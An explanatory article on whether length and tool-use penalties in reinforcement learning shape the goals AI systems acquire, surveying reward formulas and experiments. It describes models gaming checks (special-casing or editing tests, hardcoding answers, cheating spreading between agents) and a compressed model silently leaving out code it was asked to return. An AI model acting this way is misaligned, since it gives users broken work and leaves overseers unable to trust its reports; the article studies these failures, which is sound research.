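# Does efficiency pressure in training shape the goals AI systems acquire?

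## What is efficiency pressure, and what would it mean for it to shape a goal?

Efficiency pressure is any feature of training that favours an AI system for being smaller or for using less computation, text or time. For example, a developer might score a correct two-page answer above an equally correct ten-page one. The aim is to save money and waiting time. But a system rewarded more for succeeding with fewer resources may learn either to do the job efficiently or to do less of it, and the two can look alike from the outside. The open question is whether the pressure changes only how many resources a system uses or also what it pursues.

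### How training works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a word. Its output depends on its parameters, usually billions of numbers, which training adjusts. Developers first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Most then train it to imitate selected examples of good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. As Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, the model responds to a prompt, each response receives a number called the reward, and the algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. One complete attempt is called a rollout. For an agent, a model that acts through tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, a single rollout can take dozens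 of steps.

The checker is whatever decides if an output earns reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compares three kinds: a model fitted to people's preferences, an AI judge, and a program such as a set of software tests. All of them replace a rich human aim with a simple score. Programs seem the hardest to fool, but they commonly check only the end result. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. A checker that reads only the answer gives a lucky guess the same reward as a careful derivation.

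Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model already does. Clay and colleagues tried to teach several models to produce one line from a film, rewarding only the exact string. A model that started with about a 3.5% chance of producing the line learned it after a slow start, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. Partial credit for near misses can avoid this problem. Under an all-or-nothing reward, efficiency pressure should likewise be able to strengthen a shortcut only if the model sometimes uses it already.

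Developers want cheaper outputs mostly for commercial reasons. *Goodbye to tokenmaxxing and hello to token efficiency* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that AI companies bill their customers by the token. Hess (2026), in *OpenAI engineers claim to discover way to cut inference costs in half*, links developers' search for token efficiency to business users' enormous bills, and Martindale (2026), in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold*, describes developers pursuing savings as hard as capability. There is also a technical reason, which is that models with long chains of thought often write at length about trivial questions. Researchers call this overthinking, and Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, report that very long reasoning does not consistently improve results.

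### What developers charge for

The most direct form of efficiency pressure applies to the length of a model's output. A length penalty is a term in the reward that lowers the score for every extra token. A fixed token budget instead caps the total. *Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) describes a training method that gives the model several problems to solve within one budget, for example 5,120 tokens for three problems. According to the paper, tokens within the budget carry no penalty, but a model that rambles on the first problem may run out before it finishes the third and lose the reward for it.

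When training agents, developers may penalize tool calls instead. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More!*, reduced the reward for a correct answer as the number of calls rose. They assumed that each model needs some minimum number of calls to answer each question, and they estimated that minimum from the successful rollout with the fewest calls. Their models made up to 68.3% fewer calls at comparable accuracy.

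Other savings come from reducing the computation inside the network. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to produce each token. Early exiting means stopping before the last layer, or before the end of the reasoning, once an answer seems good enough. Developers can also shrink the model by training a smaller one to imitate its outputs (distillation), deleting parameters that contribute little (pruning), or storing each parameter less precisely (quantization).

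These measures act on behaviour in different ways. A penalty on length or tool use gives some rollouts more reward than others, so it selects among things the model might do. The number of layers caps how many computations the model can run in sequence before producing the next token, but it doesn't select among behaviours. The discussion beneath *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on how training shapes what AI systems seek, makes this distinction, though it leaves open the possibility that a training algorithm might favour shorter computations even below the cap.

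A budget that a user states in a prompt differs from all of these. An instruction to answer in under a hundred words changes no parameters, and its effect ends with the conversation. Some methods combine training with stated budgets. L1, one of the methods that *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses for comparison, trains a model to respect whatever token budget the user names. If such a model writes briefly for someone who asked for brevity, it is following an instruction, so its brevity is poor evidence of a lasting tendency to minimise effort. *One Policy, Any Budget* (2026) goes further with search agents. Its reward for a correct answer grows with the share of the budget left over, which favours using less even when the budget is generous.

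### One bug and several ways to deal with it

Suppose a developer gives an agent a small program that converts Roman numerals into ordinary numbers. The program returns 6 for IV because it adds up the values of the letters without checking whether a smaller value comes before a larger one. The developer asks the agent to fix it. The checker runs five tests, which the agent can read, and the rollout gets a reward if all five pass.

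The agent can add the missing subtraction rule and run the tests. It can make the same edit and submit it without running them. Or it can special-case the five tests, with one line that returns 4 for IV, another that returns 9 for IX, and so on, without adding the rule, so that XL still comes out as 60. All three earn the same reward if the unchecked edit is correct.

The developer wants a program that handles any numeral. Passing the five tests is a proxy for that, meaning it coincides with the intended outcome in training but can diverge from it later. Submitting without a check is a shortcut, a strategy that takes less effort and usually earns the reward but skips work the task was meant to require. Special-casing is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting a flaw in how success is checked, without doing the intended task. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists other hacks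 from software repair, including altering the test machinery and searching the web for the published fix. Reward hacks are often shortcuts too, but not always. An agent that searches a file system for the checker's source code may use far more effort than an honest repair would have taken.

A heuristic is a rule of thumb, such as "start with the function named in the error message", that works in familiar situations without representing the outcome it serves. A goal is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers towards across varied situations, including ones unlike its training. This definition requires no claim about inner desires. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* similarly treats a motivation as something that favours actions expected to lead to some result, and uses the term to predict what the system does. The essay acknowledges that this is a weak requirement,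 since any behaviour fits some collection of narrow motives, each tied to one context. Saying that the agent has the goal of passing tests is therefore informative only if that one goal predicts its behaviour in situations it wasn't trained on.

Proxies can be goals in this sense. The *AI Goals Forecast*, part of AI 2027, a scenario about the development of advanced AI, describes a system whose goals correlate with reward during training, but pursuing them does not maximize it in new settings. In the Roman numeral case, the worry would be an agent that pursues passing tests in every setting and treats working software as just one way to get them.

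### Three hypotheses

The shortcut hypothesis holds that efficiency pressure favours shortcuts and proxies. Under this pressure, the rollouts that satisfy the checker with the least work earn the most, and skipping steps reduces work. Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that training drifts into a checker's blind spots because high scores are "computationally cheaper" there. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that speed might favour a patchwork of context-specific heuristics over a general aim, although it adds that such patchworks do worse in new situations. Whether efficiency pressure favours a shortcut depends on how much work it takes compared with the honest solution. The subtraction rule takes about three lines and the special cases take five, so an agent that spots the bug at once saves nothing by cheating. The hypothesis is strongest where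 honest work takes a lot of effort and the checker cannot tell it from the imitation.

The opposite view, the robustness hypothesis, is that efficiency pressure removes waste and leaves more robust behaviour. Clay and colleagues, for example, added a length penalty to their film-quotation task so that a model could not earn the reward by rambling. In the tool-call experiments, Wang and colleagues argue that agents with unpenalised access to search rely on it even when they could answer unaided, and that a penalty makes them develop their own reasoning. The argument also applies to the running example. With five hundred tests instead of five, the general rule is much shorter than the list of special cases, so pressure towards brevity favours the honest repair. However, *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong tool penalties early in training may teach a model to avoid tools altogether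 instead of recognising where they help.

On the cost-only hypothesis, efficiency pressure changes the resources a model uses but not its goals. The 68.3% cut in tool calls at comparable accuracy fits this hypothesis and the other two equally well, because accuracy on the usual questions would stay level whether the model had stopped making unnecessary calls or found a shortcut. Results for other properties are mixed. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that shortening the chain of thought frequently weakened safety, resistance to hallucination or performance across languages, so more than resource use had changed. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports that the reasoning mostly became a less faithful reflection of what determines the answer, but the models acknowledged biasing influences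 about as often as before. Neither result shows that a model acquired a new goal. For example, a model that handles dangerous requests worse after its reasoning is shortened may just have lost a skill.

More than one of these hypotheses could be right, even for the same model. Mild pressure with a strict checker might remove waste, while heavy pressure with a lax checker might teach the model to take shortcuts.

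### Telling a changed habit from a changed goal

Ordinary test scores cannot separate the hypotheses, because the intended goal and its proxies lead to the same action on ordinary tasks. The useful evidence comes from situations where they lead to different actions. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) uses twenty small Python tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicts the specification, so an honest solution has to fail that test. The researchers counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the test file, or if its code passed the contradictory test after they restored the original tests. In the running example, the contradictory test would pass only if the program converted IV to 6. An agent that steers towards correct conversion would leave that test failing and ideally report the conflict, while one that steers towards passing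 tests would write the wrong answer into the program.

*SpecBench* (2026), a set of thirty large programming tasks, subtracts an agent's score on held-out tests from its score on the tests used for validation, and treats the gap as a measure of reward hacking. The measure is useful but rather imprecise, because weaker models show larger gaps, which may partly reflect an inability to write code that works in complicated use.

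Whichever measure researchers choose, they need to compare two copies of a model whose training differs only in efficiency pressure, because cheating and brevity both occur without it. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found that three commercial coding agents hardcoded test cases in at most 2.1% of 145 clearly stated problems, but in two to four of nine ambiguous ones. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the model's explanations shrank from roughly 250 words to fewer than 50, even though the reward depended only on whether the final label was correct. An experimenter who saw only the short explanations could easily have attributed them to a length penalty.

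Suppose the copy trained under efficiency pressure special-cases more tests than its twin. Its habits, at least, have changed. To find out whether its goal has changed too, an experimenter has to put the agent in a situation where the habit and the goal would lead to different behavior. The experimenter could make the honest repair take less effort than special-casing, or block special-casing but leave some other, unfamiliar way to fool the checker. A habit should then misfire or disappear, whereas an agent with the goal of passing tests should find the new way to pass and use it even when it takes more effort. Saving effort could also have become a goal in itself, in which case the agent would keep skipping checks even after being told that effort doesn't matter and only accuracy does.

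A test of whether training shaped an agent's goals needs to control the agent's surroundings as carefully as its training, because surroundings can change behavior even when the model's parameters stay the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat on it. The model's parameters were the same throughout, but 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, the cheating rate was 70% among those that had seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rate fell to 39%.

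## How do length penalties change what is rewarded?

If the reward depends only on correctness, a correct rollout of 500 tokens gets the same reward as a correct rollout of 5,000. A length penalty gives the shorter one a higher reward. This difference affects what the model learns because most algorithms for training reasoning models sample a group of rollouts for the same problem and calculate each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that rollout's reward. Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. So if every rollout in a group is correct, a length penalty gives the longer ones a negative advantage, and the model becomes less likely to produce them even though they are correct.

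### Four designs

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use this reward:

reward = 1[correct] × (1 − α·σ(z))

The first term is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. z is the rollout's standardised length, which is its length minus the average length of the correct rollouts for the same problem, divided by the standard deviation of those correct rollouts' lengths. The sigmoid function σ maps z to a value between 0 and 1, with σ(0) = 0.5, and the developer sets the strength α anywhere from 0 to just under 1. At α = 0.4, a correct answer earns 0.8 if its length is average and 0.6 if it is extremely long. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. Because z compares rollouts for the same problem, a competition problem that takes 10,000 tokens carries no heavier penalty than a sum that takes 200.

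*ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler method, a hard cutoff. The model gets a reward of 1 if a correct answer appears within the first L tokens, and 0 otherwise. Under a limit of 4,000 tokens, correct answers of 500 and 3,900 tokens get the same reward, so the limit puts direct pressure only on rollouts that would exceed it. The researchers lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 to 3,000 to 2,000 tokens. The average response length of a model with 1.5 billion parameters fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while its accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks rose from 56.8% to 57.4%. QwQ-32B, a larger model already trained with reinforcement learning, roughly halved its response length and lost about three points of accuracy. These results make the method look slightly better than it is, because at each stage the researchers picked the version of the model with the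 shortest responses among those whose validation accuracy had fallen by no more than a tenth.

The small model averaged 5,631 tokens on AIME, a math competition for strong high-school students, so it had not learned to stop at 2,000. It still wrote more when the problems were harder, rather than following a fixed rule about length.

The third design lets the user choose a target length. Models do not necessarily have this ability to begin with: when Arora and Zanette asked a 7-billion-parameter model to answer in fewer than 256 tokens, it wrote 3,435 on average, and when they allowed 4,096 it wrote 3,815. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model to comply, using a reward that *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* gives as:

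reward = 1[correct] − α·|target − length|

An answer that is 300 tokens too short loses as much reward as one that is 300 tokens too long, so the formula doesn't reward brevity itself. The penalty also applies to wrong answers. Because the formula subtracts the penalty instead of multiplying by a discount, a correct answer that misses the target by enough can receive a lower reward than a wrong answer that hits it. A second version, L1-Max, treats the target as a maximum. *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), on a reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver, describes training the model to match the exact target for about 300 steps, then using L1-Max for about 100 steps to shorten the reasoning further where possible.

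Kimi k1.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a reward that ranks each rollout against the others in its group. The length score is:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

The length score, λ, is +0.5 for the shortest rollout in a group and −0.5 for the longest. A correct answer earns 1 plus β·λ, where β is the weight on length. A wrong answer can lose reward for being long but cannot gain any for being short. Because λ is relative to the group, the longest rollout still scores −0.5 after all the rollouts have become shorter, even if it would have been the shortest a week earlier. Arora and Zanette's z has the same property, whereas a fixed cutoff stops directly rewarding shorter answers once they fit within it. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* applied several designs to the same models. In one 8-billion-parameter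 model, the hard cutoff shortened the reasoning by 42% and the group-relative reward by 65%.

### What the savings cost

Arora and Zanette used about 3,200 mathematics problems and only 100 steps of reinforcement learning to train two models that DeepSeek had distilled from its larger R1. The table gives average tokens and accuracy for the 7-billion-parameter model. The results after training are averages over three runs.

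| Benchmark | Before training | α = 0 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 1,547 / 92.0% | 1,271 / 92.6% | 528 / 90.3% | 133 / 83.6% |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | 4,086 / 93.2% | 3,416 / 92.7% | 2,568 / 91.0% | 1,678 / 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 (competition) | 12,837 / 56.3% | 11,800 / 54.1% | 10,802 / 53.0% | 8,798 / 49.9% |
| Logical Deduction | 3,905 / 82.6% | 3,411 / 82.2% | 2,485 / 80.6% | 1,627 / 77.7% |
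| CommonSenseQA | 727 / 67.0% | 623 / 66.2% | 524 / 66.2% | 415 / 65.3% |

At α = 0.1 the model used about 65% fewer tokens on GSM8K and lost 1.7 points of accuracy. It used 37% fewer on MATH500 and lost 2.2 points, and 16% fewer on AIME and lost 3.3 points, which is one question on a thirty-question test. The savings are largest on easy problems because the model's answers to them vary most in length. On GSM8K the shortest correct answer was on average 44% shorter than the mean correct answer to the same question, compared with 26% on AIME. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model wrote more than a page, covering Boolean algebra, the Peano axioms and toy cars. After training at α = 0.4 it answered in a few sentences.

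The column for α = 0 is the fairest baseline, since it shows the same training without a length penalty. Answers became shorter there too. Arora and Zanette traced this to the software, which averaged the training signal over the tokens of each response and so gave short correct answers a stronger push per token than long ones. When they corrected this, the average token saving across the three mathematics benchmarks fell from about 15% to under 1%. The training had therefore included some unintended efficiency pressure. Measured against α = 0, the penalty at α = 0.1 saved only about 8% of tokens on AIME, around half of the headline figure, but it still saved 58% on GSM8K.

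The model was trained only on maths problems, but its answers to logic puzzles and common-sense questions also became shorter. A goal of saving tokens would explain this, but a general habit of writing less would explain it equally well. The experiment included no case in which the two would lead to different behaviour.

Comparing reinforcement learning with plain imitation shows how much it matters that wrong answers earn zero reward. Arora and Zanette sampled eight solutions per problem, kept the shortest correct one, and trained the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate those solutions. Its AIME accuracy fell from 56.3% to 18.3%. One likely reason is that the imitation data contain only short answers that were correct. In reinforcement learning, the model also produces short answers that are wrong, and giving them zero reward discourages answering that way.

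### When a shortcut earns more than careful work

The zero does not always count for enough. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a model has two ways of handling a certain kind of problem. The careful strategy includes a check of the result and succeeds 95% of the time. The shortcut omits the check and succeeds 90% of the time. Careful answers are one standard deviation longer than the average correct answer (z = +1, σ = 0.73), and shortcut answers are one standard deviation shorter (z = −1, σ = 0.27). With these values held fixed, the expected rewards under Arora and Zanette's formula are:

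careful: 0.95 × (1 − 0.73α)

shortcut: 0.90 × (1 − 0.27α)

Without a length penalty, the careful strategy earns more reward than the shortcut, 0.95 against 0.90. Their rewards are equal at an α of about 0.11, and above that the shortcut earns more. At α = 0.4, the careful strategy earns about 0.67 and the shortcut about 0.80.

The formula still guarantees that any correct answer earns more than any wrong one. At α = 0.4, a careful success earns 0.71 and a failure earns 0. But the guarantee applies to single answers, and the choice here is between two strategies that both usually work. Over a hundred attempts, the shortcut earns about 0.18 extra on each of its 90 successes, a total gain of about 16.6. It gives up five successes worth 0.71 each, a total loss of about 3.5. Arora and Zanette prove that under idealised assumptions the best possible model always gives the shortest correct answer,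 with no loss of accuracy, but a real model often cannot be that brief and that reliable at once.

Holding σ fixed is a simplification, since z depends on which answers the model currently gives, but it makes little difference here. If nine in ten correct answers came from the shortcut, and each strategy had one typical length, the threshold would be about 0.09 instead of 0.11. The gap in reliability matters much more. A shortcut that worked only 60% of the time would earn more reward than the longer strategy only if α were above about 0.66.

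The other designs reward the same two strategies differently. Suppose the careful answers take 3,000 tokens and the shortcut answers 1,500. The careful strategy earns more under a cutoff of 4,000 tokens, but nothing under a cutoff of 2,000. With L1's exact target, the length the user requests can determine which strategy earns more, and a request for 3,000 tokens favours the careful strategy on both accuracy and length. With Kimi's reward, if these are the longest and shortest answers in the group, the shortcut earns more once β exceeds about 0.05.

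A complete switch from the careful strategy to the shortcut would lower accuracy by five points. Arora and Zanette report drops of similar size, from about one point to nine depending on the benchmark and α. These drops could mean that the model changed strategy, but a model that followed the same strategy less well would also lose a few points.

None of the four rewards distinguishes a check that catches errors from a sentence that repeats the question. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) calls this credit confounding, meaning that the penalty falls on every token of a long answer whether or not the token helped. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) proposes a finer penalty that applies only when an answer exceeds the median length of the correct answers in its group. The penalty grows with the excess length and falls mostly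 on the steps that seem least important. Whether this would protect the check in the example depends on how the method measures importance. Most checks find no error and don't change the answer, so they could easily look unimportant.

### How the strength setting can stop working

A developer who worries about shortcuts might simply choose a small α. One common step in the training algorithm makes that useless. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which many developers use for reasoning models, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Arora and Zanette left this step out, and a short calculation shows why. Suppose every rollout in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between 1 − α and 1. Then:

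mean reward = 1 − α/2

standard deviation = α/√12

advantage of the shortest answer = (α/2) ÷ (α/√12) = √3 ≈ +1.73

advantage of the longest answer = −√3 ≈ −1.73

The α has cancelled out. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the extremes would be ±α/2, which is ±0.025 at α = 0.05 and ±0.2 at α = 0.4. The particular value √3 depends on the even spread, but α cancels for any spread because it multiplies both the differences between rewards and the standard deviation by the same factor. When Arora and Zanette trained with the division, accuracy dropped sharply as the answers rapidly shortened.

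The cancellation is complete only in groups where every answer is correct. If half the answers in a group are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.5 and comes almost entirely from correctness. At α = 0.05, the advantages of the shortest and longest correct answers then differ by about 0.1, compared with about 3.5 in an all-correct group. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore concentrates the length pressure on problems the model already solves reliably.

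This hurts the careful strategy in the example. In groups of eight rollouts, half of them careful on average, all eight succeed about 54% of the time. Only length affects the advantage in those groups, even at α = 0.01. At that α, a careful rollout's average advantage across all groups is about 0.12 higher than a shortcut's because it is right more often, but about 1.0 lower because it is longer. The shortcut therefore wins at any α above zero, not just above the earlier threshold of 0.11.

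*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) identifies a related flaw in using the group average as a baseline. Wrong answers have a length reward of zero, which distorts the average and makes the penalty on correct answers too heavy. The paper proposes comparing lengths only among correct answers and adjusting the strength of the penalty to the share of answers in the group that are correct, a rough measure of difficulty.

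### Why it matters whether wrong answers pay for length

Arora and Zanette's reward is a correct-only penalty, meaning that it penalizes length only when the answer is correct. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, tested whether such a penalty prevents collapse, which they define as a lasting fall in both length and accuracy. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model under various rewards, using GRPO with groups of sixteen. Before training, the model scored 88.8% on MATH500 with an average of 5,553 tokens. After 1,200 steps with a reward that penalized the length of every answer, right or wrong, it scored 68.0% with an average of 561 tokens, and it solved no problems on the 2025 AIME.

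Lee and colleagues explain this by what happens when all the answers in a group are wrong. If the length penalty applies to wrong answers, their rewards differ only because of length, and the shortest answer gets a positive advantage. The model therefore learns to give shorter wrong answers. The size of the difference in length hardly matters, because the advantages are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of two, they are +1 and −1 whether the answers differ by one token or by a thousand. On problems that the model solves 20% of the time, about 2.8% of groups of sixteen are entirely wrong, so this happens repeatedly over a long training run. Groups that mix right and wrong answers add a weaker but constant push in the same direction. Under a correct-only penalty, all the answers in an all-wrong group get the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the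 model learns nothing about length from them.

In all-correct groups, a correct-only penalty is still subject to the cancellation that Arora and Zanette described. Lee and colleagues trained twice with their basic correct-only reward, from different random starting points. One run ended at 84.4% with 2,255 tokens, while the other collapsed to 59.6% with 591 tokens.

One failure in two runs is weak evidence that correct-only penalties are safer. The runs meant to isolate the cause also have a problem. Lee and colleagues added a length term for wrong answers at weights of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.10, and all three runs collapsed. But the formula printed for these runs penalizes short wrong answers the most, while their explanation assumes that long ones are penalized the most. If they ran the formula as printed, something else must have shortened the answers. This problem doesn't affect the collapse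 under the uniform penalty, and the mathematical argument about all-wrong groups is sound, so correct-only penalties still seem the better choice.

Their own method keeps the correct-only bonus, measures length against a moving average of recent correct answers, and lowers the weight on length whenever accuracy drops. It almost matched the original accuracy, reaching 88.4% with 62% fewer tokens (2,134). Accuracy held steady or rose slightly on the four easier levels of MATH500 but fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest.

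### The same penalty with a better algorithm

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training algorithm causes most of the lost accuracy. The Nvidia team kept the crudest penalty, a hard cutoff at 4,000 tokens, and changed the training algorithm around it.

They divided advantages by a standard deviation computed over the whole training batch instead of over each group. A tighter length cutoff makes rewards within a group noisier, because a good answer can lose its entire reward by running slightly over the limit. The batch-wide standard deviation is more stable. With this change alone, accuracy on AIME began to recover after about 100 steps, whereas under GRPO it kept falling.

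They also loosened a cap on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The capped tokens included many like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which a model uses to start a new line of reasoning. Under the old cap, the model could learn little from the cases where starting a new line was rewarded.

The last change was to discard problems on which all sixteen rollouts failed or all sixteen succeeded. At the start of training, nearly half the problems had sixteen failures, mostly because the answers ran past the cutoff. Later, about 40% had sixteen successes. These were mostly easy problems with short answers, and they came to dominate the training. Without the filter, answers settled at around 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. So a hard cutoff can shorten answers that already fit, even though its formula doesn't reward making them shorter.

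With all three changes, a 7-billion-parameter model used an average of 2,405 tokens, down 69% from 7,747, and its accuracy rose on all five mathematics benchmarks. The gain was tiny on AIME (55.4% to 55.6%) and larger on a set of olympiad problems (58.2% to 60.5%). Liu and colleagues then tried other penalties with the same algorithm, including L1-Max. Each gave a different balance between length and accuracy, but none improved the overall trade-off.

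This weakens one argument for the shortcut hypothesis. If a change of algorithm can remove the loss of accuracy, then the losses in earlier experiments are poor evidence that brevity itself makes models less reliable. But the result doesn't show that the penalty was harmless either, because further reinforcement learning on mathematics often raises accuracy by itself and may have hidden a loss. Hou and colleagues' results fit this reading. The model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning gained slightly under the cutoff, and the two that had been through it lost two or three points. Liu and colleagues saw a similar loss when they applied a version of their method to a stronger model, Nemotron-8B. Its answers became 55% shorter and its AIME accuracy fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They attributed the loss to the limited quality of public training data and recovered it by merging part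 of the parameter changes back into the original model, though this made the answers somewhat longer.

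## Do models trained to be brief cut corners?

A model can shorten its answers by cutting repetition or by skipping work, and accuracy scores don't distinguish the two very well. Better evidence comes from examining what the shortened reasoning still contains, and from using tasks where skipped work shows up in the result.

### Fewer second thoughts

Arora and Zanette counted how often a model backtracked, dropping one line of reasoning to try another, in answers to MATH500 problems. At α = 0.4 the average fell from 19.1 to 6.4 per answer. *AALC* (2025), which describes another way to train for short reasoning, traces most of the excess length to verification and to "subgoal setting", where the model states intermediate targets. Its method reduced both. So these models write less partly because they check and reconsider less, not only because they phrase things more tightly.

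Shorter answers also have less room for backtracks, though. At the same setting, MATH500 answers became 59% shorter in the larger of Arora and Zanette's two models and 74% shorter in the smaller one. A two-thirds drop in backtracks is about what we would expect from the shorter length alone.

In a two-week project in early 2026, two researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on about 2,400 maths problems with Arora and Zanette's reward. They measured how often it wrote "wait" per token instead of counting the total, and that rate fell too. Among correct answers to the same problem, the longest had a higher rate of "wait" than the shortest, so a penalty that favours the shortest also favours reconsidering less. The effect was less clear outside the training problems. On multiple-choice questions, the overall rate was about the same with or without a length penalty in training.

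Backtracking less hurts performance only when the task requires backtracking. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (2025), models first learned from worked solutions with a fixed number of backtracks and then trained with reinforcement learning. Examples with no backtracks worked best for Arc-1D, a set of pattern puzzles, while Sudoku needed examples with many. On Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, a model with 2 billion parameters solved 47.6% of problems after examples with one backtrack, 35.2% after examples with none and 29.3% after examples with three. Khullar and Panda similarly conclude in *Reasoning Models Reason Inefficiently* that backtracking can help a model reach the right answer, but that the reasoning still contains more than the task requires.

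Yu et al. (2026), in *Stop Unnecessary Reflection*, penalized both needless reflection and length. They started from the same two models as Arora and Zanette and report that answers became 53.1% shorter in the smaller model and 35.0% shorter in the larger, while accuracy rose by 5.8% and 2.7%. Much of what looks like checking in these models must be fairly useless.

Models trained to be brief lose accuracy when they cut more reasoning than the task allows. *AALC* reports a critical answer length for each benchmark. Accuracy holds or improves while the average length stays above it and falls sharply below it. Arora and Zanette's smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, seems to have gone below the critical length for logic puzzles, which were not part of its training. At α = 0.4 its puzzle answers shrank by 86%, from 9,246 tokens to 1,326, and its accuracy fell from 45.0% to 24.1%. The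 same training without a length penalty left accuracy at 39.0%, though with wide variation between runs. Both drops were smaller on MATH500, where answers shrank by 74% and accuracy fell from 83.3% to 74.9%. One likely reason is that the zero reward for wrong answers discouraged excessive cutting only in maths, so the model did not learn how much reasoning a logic puzzle needs.

### Proofreading by the paragraph

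The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B found a case where the model changed its method, whereas on the puzzles it may have only used its old method badly. They gave it a text of about 2,500 tokens with one misspelling, "independant", and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before the training, the model recited the text word by word and gave the right count in 94% of attempts. After 100 steps at α = 0.4, this fell to 84%. In half of the failures, the model had gone through the text paragraph by paragraph and found no errors.

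With 100 attempts per model, the gap between 6 failures and 16 is about 2.3 standard errors, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. The breakdown of the failures makes it more convincing. About 8 of the 16 involved the new method, reading by the paragraph, and the other 8 are close to the original model's 6, so most of the added errors came with the new method.

The model chose its method at the start of its chain of thought, before reaching the part that the choice would shorten. This is hard to explain if the penalty only trims filler words. Reading by the paragraph looks like a shortcut in the strict sense, because it takes much less text and skips the word-by-word check that the task requires. The model had learned this from maths problems alone. Its accuracy on the 2025 AIME did not decline, so a developer who tested only the maths would have missed the change.

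When the researchers prompted the model to think step by step, it went back to reciting the words. The training had changed the model's default method but hadn't removed the old one.

The test used one text with one misspelling. It also compared the penalized model with the same model before any reinforcement learning, not with a model trained on the same problems without a length penalty. Some of the change could therefore come from the maths training rather than the penalty.

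### Code left out

The same researchers did include a copy trained without a length penalty in a test of refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does. Each task came from an existing benchmark and gave the model the code of a class, a group of related functions called methods. The model had to turn one method into a standalone function, update any other method that used it, and return the complete working code. The researchers sampled 50 attempts per task from the original Qwen3-4B, from the copy without a penalty after 100 training steps, and from their most compressed copy, which they trained for 100 steps at α = 0.4 and another 60 at α = 0.6.

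The compressed copy's accuracy dropped steeply on two of the tasks. It wrote the new function correctly, then copied out the class up to where the old method had been. It often stopped there, leaving out every later method. None of the missing methods needed changing.

The researchers then reordered the code so that a later method did need an edit, and the model's performance recovered fully. They concluded that the model was lazy about copying existing code but still made all the critical changes, and so completed the task "in essence".

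That is a little generous, because the request was for the full code, and a user who replaced the old file with the model's output would lose working methods. The model also gave no warning, and an AI judge that read its chain of thought could not detect that it would leave anything out. A human programmer might well send a colleague only the changed part of a file, but would normally say so.

The researchers' length penalty probably contributed, because it counted the tokens of the final answer as well as the chain of thought. The answer to a maths problem can shrink to a number or a formula without losing anything, but in refactoring the final answer is the code itself. Penalising only the chain of thought would give the model less reason to leave code out, although the habit of brevity might still spread to the final answer.

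These two tests are case studies. The researchers chose the spelling task because they expected a shortcut, and they examined the two refactoring tasks because accuracy had dropped so much there. This is a sensible way to learn how a failure works, but it doesn't show how common such failures are. The model is also small by current standards. A larger model might copy and check more reliably in few tokens, or it might be better at finding work to skip.

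### Refusals and ordinary conversation

Cutting corners could also affect which requests a model agrees to. The researchers gave three models 2,500 prompts about fraud and deception. They expected a length penalty to produce more flat refusals and more full compliance without caveats, because both kinds of response are short.

Only the first prediction held. Compared with training at α = 0, training at α = 0.4 raised the share of flat refusals by roughly five percentage points in Qwen3-4B, eight in the 7-billion-parameter model that Arora and Zanette used, and three in Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-8B. Refusals with an explanation became rarer. The share of requests that the models complied with changed only slightly, and not in the same direction for every model. The penalty mostly changed how the models refused, which fits the cost-only hypothesis, though users with an innocent purpose get an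 explanation less often.

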